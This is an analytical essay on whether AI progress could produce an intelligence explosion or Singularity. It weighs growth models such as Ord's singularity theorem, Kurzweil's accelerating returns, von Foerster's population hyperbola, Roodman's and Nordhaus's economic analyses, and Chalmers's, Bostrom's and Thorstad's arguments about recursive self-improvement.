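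A more basic difficulty with the scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend is that capability on it can't become infinite, whatever value of p researchers measure as it rises. The scale measures how far a system has reduced its errors towards the lowest achievable level on each task, so it has a maximum.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation by letting the speed of progress be any positive function of capability, f(A). Capability then takes a time of dA/f(A) to rise by a small step dA. The sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is how long capability takes to become infinite, so a mathematical singularity occurs only if the sum is finite.

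The function f(A) = A log A falls between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Growth is faster than exponential because the percentage growth rate, log A, rises with capability. But successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit, so capability is finite on every date. Capability grows as an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, with time in years, it reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and a 21-digit number after three. Other functions, including A log A log log A, behave the same way, and some produce even faster growth without reaching infinity.

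Such a function could arise if there are A AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. According to Ord, Kurzweil, the most famous advocate of the Singularity, preferred this form for much the same reason. Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, so he did not expect a mathematical singularity.

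A rising growth rate therefore does not show that capability is heading for infinity. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a mathematical singularity unless researchers already know the form of the equation. Jafari and colleagues' test provides some evidence but does not settle the question.

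### How long each round takes

The equations so far assume that every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. But developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. The time for one round of this loop is the generation time, and Ord thinks it largely determines what an explosion can look like.

Ray Solomonoff, who pioneered the mathematics of machine learning, gave an early example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's retelling, Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The third takes six months. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

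This result depends on the rounds getting shorter without limit. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings still end after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks and ends at year 4. By then speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. After that it doubles every three months. This is exponential growth again, but at 16-fold a year it is much faster than at the start. By year 10 speed has risen more than 500-million-fold, compared with 32-fold if every doubling had taken two years.

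The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double with each generation of machines for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, the generations take 2, 2/4, 2/9 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2, 2/2, 2/3 years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

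Ord's Singularity Theorem makes the requirement exact. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the amount of capability it adds. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞.

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into endless steps. Both conditions are necessary, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total, and even infinitely many gains can have a total that stays below some ceiling. Together they are sufficient, because capability then passes every finite level before that time ends.

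Two of Ord's examples show that, under the theorem, a curve that never becomes infinite can be far more dramatic to live through than one that does. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability reaches a 620-digit number after four rounds, in little more than two units of time, but it never becomes infinite because the times have no finite sum. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n. The times add up to about 100.6, so capability becomes infinite then, although it has only reached about 70 after 50 units of time.

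Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different kind of model, in which research effort depends on the level of capability a fixed time earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite. With a delay of three months and the other numbers in their example, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Their proof assumes that all feedback is delayed, so it would not cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback loop.

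Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. They vary enormously among the loops that might contribute. A successor to the current method of printing chips takes decades to develop, a better way of training a large model takes months, and changes to the software around a finished model can take seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of useful changes if the rest stays the same. Kelly makes a related argument against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on cells or particles take a certain amount of calendar time, however clever the experimenter. This supports a minimum length for many kinds of round, though it doesn't show that AI research must be slow, since much of it takes place inside computers.

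### When infinity is ordinary

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 10 per cent of some set of tasks, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per mistake is 10 at first, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This is hyperbolic growth with a mathematical singularity, even though the system's accuracy has only risen steadily from 90 to 100 per cent.

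Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it. The one at the centre of the black hole remains in every choice of coordinates, and Ord calls that kind essential. (This is not the sense the phrase has in complex analysis, from which Ulam seems to have borrowed it.)

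The time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Ord points out that it behaves somewhat like the average number of tasks per mistake. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, but it might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Efficiency, the quantity that avoided Kelly's objection, has the same limitation. Even with unlimited computing power, current methods might fail at tasks where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one.

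### What a finite explosion would look like

Ord expects that there is a shortest possible generation time and, somewhere above it all, a highest achievable level of capability. If each round also improves capability by about the same percentage, an explosion would pass through several phases:

- Human researchers produce exponential growth at roughly the familiar pace.
- AI systems take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The percentage growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
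- The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- Capability approaches its ceiling and the curve flattens.

Solomonoff's example with the three-month floor follows the second and third of these phases. The hyperbolic equations might describe the second phase well but would fail long before the date when they reach infinity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since these would show how much longer the acceleration could last.

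These phases show where the objection that nothing real becomes infinite applies. Kelly argues that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity have limits, so intelligence must have one too. Ord is not sure anyone in the field disagrees. Physicists commonly take an infinity in a model as a sign that the model stops working before that point, and Ord reads the equations of an intelligence explosion the same way. In an earlier case outside AI, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population in 1960 and found that the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. That date is now weeks away, and Li and colleagues note that the world's population is still finite.

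The objection therefore defeats the literal idea of the Singularity as a date on which capability becomes infinite, but it doesn't show that the limit is close. Kelly asks what evidence there is that people are not already at that limit. Yudkowsky replies that the same question, asked about chimpanzees, would have ruled out human beings, and that a supernova is dangerous even though its temperature is finite. If the physical limit is far enough above the human level, capability could rise a millionfold and stay finite. Ord notes that even if AI only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of its curve, people would have to cope with a decade of advances every year.

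## Do long-run trends point to a Singularity?

Von Foerster's hyperbola is one of several long-run trends that people have extrapolated to something like a Singularity. The most influential is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which generalizes from the falling price of computing to all technology.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each one he gives the speed that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. His points curve upwards on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

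He fitted this formula to the data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2050 | about 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

The doubling time keeps shrinking, but the formula has a finite value for every year, so it contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil writes that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the curve looks like a sudden break only to people who can't keep up with it.

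He also offers a model of why this happens. Computing power rises in proportion to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and people gain new knowledge in proportion to the computing power they have. This gives dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, so that dW/dt = cNW. If N grows exponentially, W grows double exponentially. (The solution he prints has only the square of time in the exponent, which is a slower curve, but his assumptions do lead to the faster one.)

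Kurzweil assumes much of what his model is supposed to explain. In the model, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount to knowledge, so discoveries never get harder as knowledge grows. Growth is faster than exponential only because he also assumes that spending will keep growing exponentially. If spending levelled off, the model would produce only ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil extends his argument from computers to technology in general by treating technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage provides better tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years, and the main steps of the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions. By the year 1000, a fundamental change of method took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that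 the doubling is speeding up. On that basis, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

His other charts show trends such as computer memory, communication speeds and the number of internet hosts. These are nearly all information technologies. A later wording of the law, quoted by Business Insider, covers only "fundamental measures of information technology". This narrower version is much easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that medicine or transport will improve at the same pace. A Singularity that transforms human life seems to need the broader version.

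The broader version also lacks a unit for measuring progress. Anyone can check how much computing a dollar buys, but it is unclear what 20,000 years of progress would consist of. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that Kurzweil's figures soon become absurd if taken literally. In one version, progress doubles in 14 years, then again in seven. If the intervals kept halving, as in Solomonoff's example, progress would be infinite after 28 years, which Kurzweil rules out.

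### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that growth that looks exponential is usually the first part of an S-curve. According to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student page at Stanford, his examples include world population and oil production, which both grew explosively and then slowed. The page also quotes Gordon Moore, who said in 2005 that his law could not hold forever because of "the nature of exponentials".

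An S-curve is hard to distinguish from exponential growth early on. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it reaches 31, compared with 32 if it kept doubling without limit. After ten years it reaches 506 instead of 1,024, and after fifteen it reaches 970 instead of 32,768. Measurements with an error of a few per cent could not reveal the ceiling during the first five years.

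Kurzweil agrees that every individual technology follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and predicted that three-dimensional circuits would take over. He argues that a new technology has always been ready to replace the old one. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors and transistors to integrated circuits, and computing kept getting cheaper throughout.

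This answers the simplest form of the objection, since the trend is older than the chip and has continued through four changes of technology. But four cases are not many, and the law doesn't explain why a successor should be ready in time. A chain of S-curves could also form one larger S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that this will happen eventually, when intelligence has saturated the universe, but he thinks the limits are more than a century away. The price data can't show whether he is right, for the same reason that the first five years in the example couldn't show the ceiling.

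### Whose milestones?

The wider claim about evolution and history depends on which events one counts. People remember recent events in detail but group distant ones together. A historian in the year 3000 might treat the personal computer, the web and the smartphone as a single milestone, and much of the recent acceleration would disappear. Modis, who compiled one of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil plotted in his 2005 book, fitted an S-curve to his own milestones and concluded that the pace of change was already close to its peak.

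Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science, doubts in *Singular Simplicity* that technology has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent during her lifetime. Nordmann was born in 1956 and could name only computers and reproductive technologies, such as the birth-control pill, as having a comparable effect in his lifetime.

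One reader who began with the same impression changed his mind as he listed the changes since about 1957, including magnetic resonance imaging, satellite navigation, container shipping and cheap air travel. Nordmann's comparison, like Kurzweil's milestones, is therefore open to the objection that it depends on someone's choice of what matters. The child mortality figure is better evidence. It measures an effect on people's lives, and it can't fall by another 80% of its original level.

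Nordmann also complains that enthusiasts apply the curve of Moore's law to unrelated fields. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain-computer interface. By 2006 the rate was 40 bits a minute, and some forecasters concluded that by 2020 it would match speech. But almost any curve can fit two measurements. A straight line through them gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential gives 1.4 million. Neither accounts for how hard the user has to concentrate to send each bit, which Nordmann considers the decisive obstacle.

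### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might continue to improve. But a Singularity also needs software as capable as a human mind, and they thought this would require a deep scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought. They argued that such understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. They called this the complexity brake.

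Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. His example was a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster, for a combined 43-million-fold improvement.

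The example shows that software can improve very quickly, but researchers already knew how to state and solve the problem, so it is weak evidence about a science of the mind. The later history of AI counts against Allen and Greaves's argument more than Kurzweil's reply does. Developers built today's leading systems by training large networks, without first working out how the brain thinks, so that scientific understanding has turned out to be less necessary than Allen and Greaves thought. The brake might still slow AI research itself if each improvement to the networks takes more work than the last.

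### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Kurzweil's curve still has decades to run, but the population curve has had more than sixty years to fail. Von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted their curve to 24 estimates, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts. They reasoned that people, unlike most animals, can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might solve its problems better and grow faster. Their formula for the population N in year t was

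N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

This is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve with a growth exponent of 2. The date 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, though the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

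The formula matched the historical estimates to within about 7 per cent on average, and it also forecast well for three decades. The table compares it with rounded United Nations estimates and, for 2026, with the figure given in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
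| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 |

Researchers disagree about when the population left the curve. Umpleby titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that the population was still ahead in 1994. According to SciTechDaily, it began to fall behind around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s.

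Part of the explanation is that the growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before the total did. The formula requires population growth to rise from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990, but the growth rate peaked in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The population was then ahead of the formula, so it took over twenty years to fall behind. Long after the formula had failed, anyone who checked only the total would have thought it still held.

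Researchers can also keep using the curve by changing the date of the singularity. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later date and still found no clear deviation from the curve. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, though they also thought the transition to slower growth had probably begun. Yakovenko, using data up to 2023, gets a date of 2030 but finds that the population departed from the curve after 2000. Instead of a singularity, he predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, a figure that already looks too low.

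Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors recommended. They were right that food would not be the main constraint, but they wrongly assumed that a larger and better organized population would grow ever faster. People in richer societies generally chose smaller families, so a larger population no longer produced faster growth, and the acceleration ended far below any physical limit on the number of people.

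Yakovenko, using better data, also finds that one hyperbola does not fit population growth over the whole period. Growth sped up sharply around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The curve that fits the years before then becomes infinite in 3130. Von Foerster and his co-authors had calculated that Elizabeth I could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30, suggesting that one law had held for centuries. On Yakovenko's figures, Elizabeth's forecast would have been wrong by about eleven centuries.

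*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) adds that such models have no mathematical singularity if growth happens in steps. If growth happens once a year, for example, the equation with a growth exponent of 2 goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and stays finite. It also warns that some forecasts look accurate by accident. One model of output per person had a singularity in 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, but the crisis had nothing to do with runaway growth.

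### From population to output

World output is a more natural place to look for a technological Singularity than population, since people can become richer without becoming more numerous. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a model to estimates of gross world product, the total value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. Its core is close to the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with A standing for output instead of capability.

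Roodman's main innovation is his treatment of chance. Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a curve to their data and treated deviations from it as noise. In Roodman's model a random shock has lasting effects, because an economy that happens to grow larger also tends to grow faster afterwards. He chooses the settings that make the actual history most probable, and the model then produces a range of possible futures instead of one date. A reader's comment on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* summarizes the result as a 50 per cent chance that output becomes infinite before 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives the result as a finite growth rate, with an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, compared with about 3 per cent now.

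Roodman does not take the infinity literally. In a technical draft of the same year, he writes that the good fit to the past suggests that "the human system is unstable" more than that growth is bound to rise. The instability could also lead to collapse, for example through environmental damage. He has since presented the approach as an "outside view", a forecast based on base rates instead of details of the present case. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), he uses it to test the ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

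Recent history fits the model poorly. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, though world output had accelerated greatly over the previous ten thousand. He explains both facts with a feedback loop. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas and so produced more output. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children, as it did for von Foerster's formula.

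A good fit to the past shows that growth did accelerate, which is evidence against the view that steady growth is the only normal kind, but it can't show whether the cause of the acceleration still operates. According to Davidson, that cause is gone, and growth would need a replacement to start accelerating again. AI is the obvious candidate, because a richer economy could build more machines that do the work of people, even if the number of people stayed the same. Ten thousand years of data from economies without AI provide very little evidence about whether that will happen.

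### Nordhaus's tests

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what economists should already see if computers were about to push growth sharply upwards. He took this approach instead of extending a curve.

One way cheaper computing could transform the economy is through demand. If computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper and people buy 2,000 times as much, they spend twice as much on it, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes more important. If they buy only 500 times as much, their spending on it halves, and overall growth increasingly depends on things that improve slowly, such as haircuts and housing. Nordhaus found that US spending had generally not shifted towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. This is a serious problem for inferring a transformed economy from Kurzweil's price charts, since the price of computing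 could fall forever without having that effect.

The other route is through production. If machines can replace workers easily enough, and continue to get cheaper, firms will use ever more capital and growth will speed up. Nordhaus checked several signs of this in US data:

- **Productivity** should grow faster and faster. It had not.
- **Wages** should also rise at an accelerating rate, because the remaining workers have more capital to work with. They had not.
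- **Capital** should grow faster than output, by a widening margin. It had not.
- **The share of income going to owners of capital** should rise. It had risen.
- **Computers, software and similar equipment** should make up a growing part of all capital. They did.

Even the two positive results were slow trends that, at their current pace, would take many decades to produce explosive growth. Nordhaus concluded that a Singularity was not near. His data end before the large AI investments of the 2020s, so they can't show whether machines have since become better substitutes for workers. But researchers can repeat his tests with new figures every year, and the tests could give a warning well before growth became explosive.

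## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion go through?

Good's argument is about what would happen once machines designed other machines, which past trends can't show. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

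1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is far more cautious than most predictions of a Singularity. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are people or machines choosing not to use that ability.

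The argument is not trivial even with this condition, because it would fail if machines stopped improving well short of AI++ when researchers had every resource they needed and tried as hard as they could.

### From AI to AI+

The first premise depends on whether people can build a machine equal to the brain, which is a separate dispute. For the second, Chalmers relies on "extendible methods", ways of producing AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to reliably produce geniuses that way. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers who had reached human level through machine learning could probably improve the learning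 algorithm or train the system for longer.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh disputes the claim about learning algorithms. He writes that progress on them has been neither quick nor easy, and that an algorithm often gets stuck at a level of performance that no adjustment can raise. But he also says that recent advances in neural networks came largely from more data and larger networks. This partly supports Chalmers, because both extend an existing method without inventing a new one.

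The second premise also needs only a small extension. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that no method can be extended without limit. In *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier paper of the same name, Chalmers answered that a modest improvement is enough to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

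### The proportionality thesis

The third premise describes the explosion. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If it is also at least 10 per cent better at designing machines, it can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. This reasoning assumes that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems", which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

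The table shows how much depends on it. Intelligence starts at 1, and each gain multiplies the level already reached.

| Gain in each round | After 50 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 117 | none |
| 10% at first, then each gain 95% as large as the one before | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The last row is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. In the middle row, even a slight decline from round to round stops the process at seven times the starting level.

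But the thesis only has to hold until systems reach superintelligence, and only for one kind of system that people can build. Chalmers suggests that superintelligence might be defined as 100 times human intelligence, which would take 49 rounds at 10 per cent a round. The observation that all growth stops eventually therefore doesn't refute him.

Chalmers also restates the argument for any ability G that amplifies itself, not only intelligence. This means that if one system has δ times as much G as another, the best system it can build must have at least δ times as much G as the best the other can build. Programming ability might qualify. After n rounds of building, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ, so it explodes if δ is above 1. Other abilities explode with G only if they are linked to it. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability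 to be happy.

His evidence for proportionality is brief. He expects a 10 per cent gain in ability to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent. He writes that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability can produce a large difference in results. Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

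Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* objects first that this example covers only a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. The paper also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer.

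Chalmers could avoid the confusion by talking only about design ability, as his restated argument allows. But Thorstad points out that the example then fails for two other reasons. Turing's machines may have had no design ability, in which case they could not have continued the series. It is also odd to call the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person small, when his work is the best evidence that it was large. Both criticisms of the example seem right to me, but neither shows that the thesis is false.

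Walsh makes the related objection that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. He considers this one of the best arguments against a Singularity. Networks that became better at recognizing speech did not thereby become better at designing networks. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general, and raw scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century.

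The networks Walsh had in mind did not improve their own algorithms, which is unsurprising because they could not write programs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found better ways to train the models it runs on, so AI can contribute to its own design. But this doesn't show that the contributions are large enough for an intelligence explosion, or that they grow from one round to the next.

A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people train a "superteacher", who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". This has the same form as Good's argument, but the conclusion is hard to believe. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits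 of the brain would eventually hold teachers back. Chalmers replies that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. That may be true, but it is a claim about how AI research works, which the form of the argument can't establish.

Chalmers came close to saying this himself. He called proportionality the key issue, was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it, and admitted that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible.

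### How hard is the next improvement?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats the difficulty of each improvement as a separate quantity:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, lists three possible speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to Thorstad, Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely.

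In Bostrom's numerical example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches about a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A simple model reproduces these figures. People supply a constant amount of effort, which on its own would double the system's intelligence, I, every 18 months. The system at first adds as much effort again, and its contribution then grows in proportion to I. Recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system that is twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve by one unit. With a constant c for the pace, this gives

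dI/dt = c(1 + I) × I.

The 1 in the brackets is the people's effort, the I beside it is the machine's effort, and the final I comes from falling recalcitrance. The table shows what happens if we change only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | I after 18 months | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | infinite | no value |
| Stays constant | 3 | about 200 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2.1 | 7 |

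Bostrom chooses the first row based on Moore's law and advances in software. He supposes that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months while people applied roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the last, so if it takes no more effort, the effort per unit halves.

Thorstad disputes both assumptions. The research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so effort was not constant. Intelligence also did not double along with the hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

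The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period, and the last doubling added about a million times as many transistors as the first. Although the effort per doubling rose, the effort per additional transistor fell enormously. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit of improvement, so Thorstad's conclusion that it rose depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

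Bostrom also gives five more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could simplify the first copied brain, let a system read the whole Library of Congress, or run a system on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but too modest to produce an explosion. The other two are that a single missing insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might suddenly start to benefit from its general reasoning ability. Thorstad thinks these only restate the hope of an explosion. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* adds that extra reading and hardware are one-off gains, which developers would probably have already used up to reach human level.

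### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines might approach the human level. He objects to the amount of growth the argument then requires. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. He gives five reasons to doubt that growth would be fast enough for long enough.

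The first objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Very rapid growth usually ends, as it did with world population, so defenders of an intelligence explosion have to explain why intelligence would keep growing through several more orders of magnitude. This objection sets the standard of proof but isn't evidence about AI. A 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". The milder word fits better because most of the paper's argument concerns missing evidence.

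Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. Anglers catch the easiest fish first, and each later catch takes longer. A better angler catches more fish, but the remaining fish still get harder to catch, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem. Walsh similarly objects that AI systems tend to improve quickly at first and then slow down. He writes that if each gain is half the one before, a system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. This is true only if the first gain is at most 50 per cent, but a larger first gain would only raise the limit.

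Progress need not slow down, however, because researchers may increase in number and ability faster than discoveries become harder to make. The outcome depends on the returns ratio, which economists have tried to measure.

The third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose a calculation takes 100 seconds and engineers make 90 seconds of it instantaneous. The whole calculation still takes 10 seconds, so it is only ten times as fast. The same could happen to AI research if machines sped up the programming but not the construction of chip factories.

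Yudkowsky (2013) offers a partial answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An intelligent system, unlike uranium slowed by control rods, can look for ways around an obstacle, and might find a method that needs fewer chips, for example. This makes bottlenecks less likely to be permanent, though it gives no reason to expect a way around every one. Chalmers would probably count a chip shortage as a defeater, in which case it could prevent the explosion without refuting his argument.

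The fourth reason is physical. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them. Walsh adds that complex systems may have limits too. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and this pattern suggests a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships for a person. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to this limit or that it must be far above them. Chalmers would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limit of what is possible. That makes some progress beyond the human level likely, but it doesn't establish that the progress would be as large as the gap between a mouse and a person.

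Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that produce it. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil found that computing power had risen exponentially while performance had risen at best linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its exponential growth would require resources to grow faster than exponentially. But this conclusion depends on the units used to measure intelligence, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows. Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to propose a better measure, and they would need one that tracks the ability to design AI.

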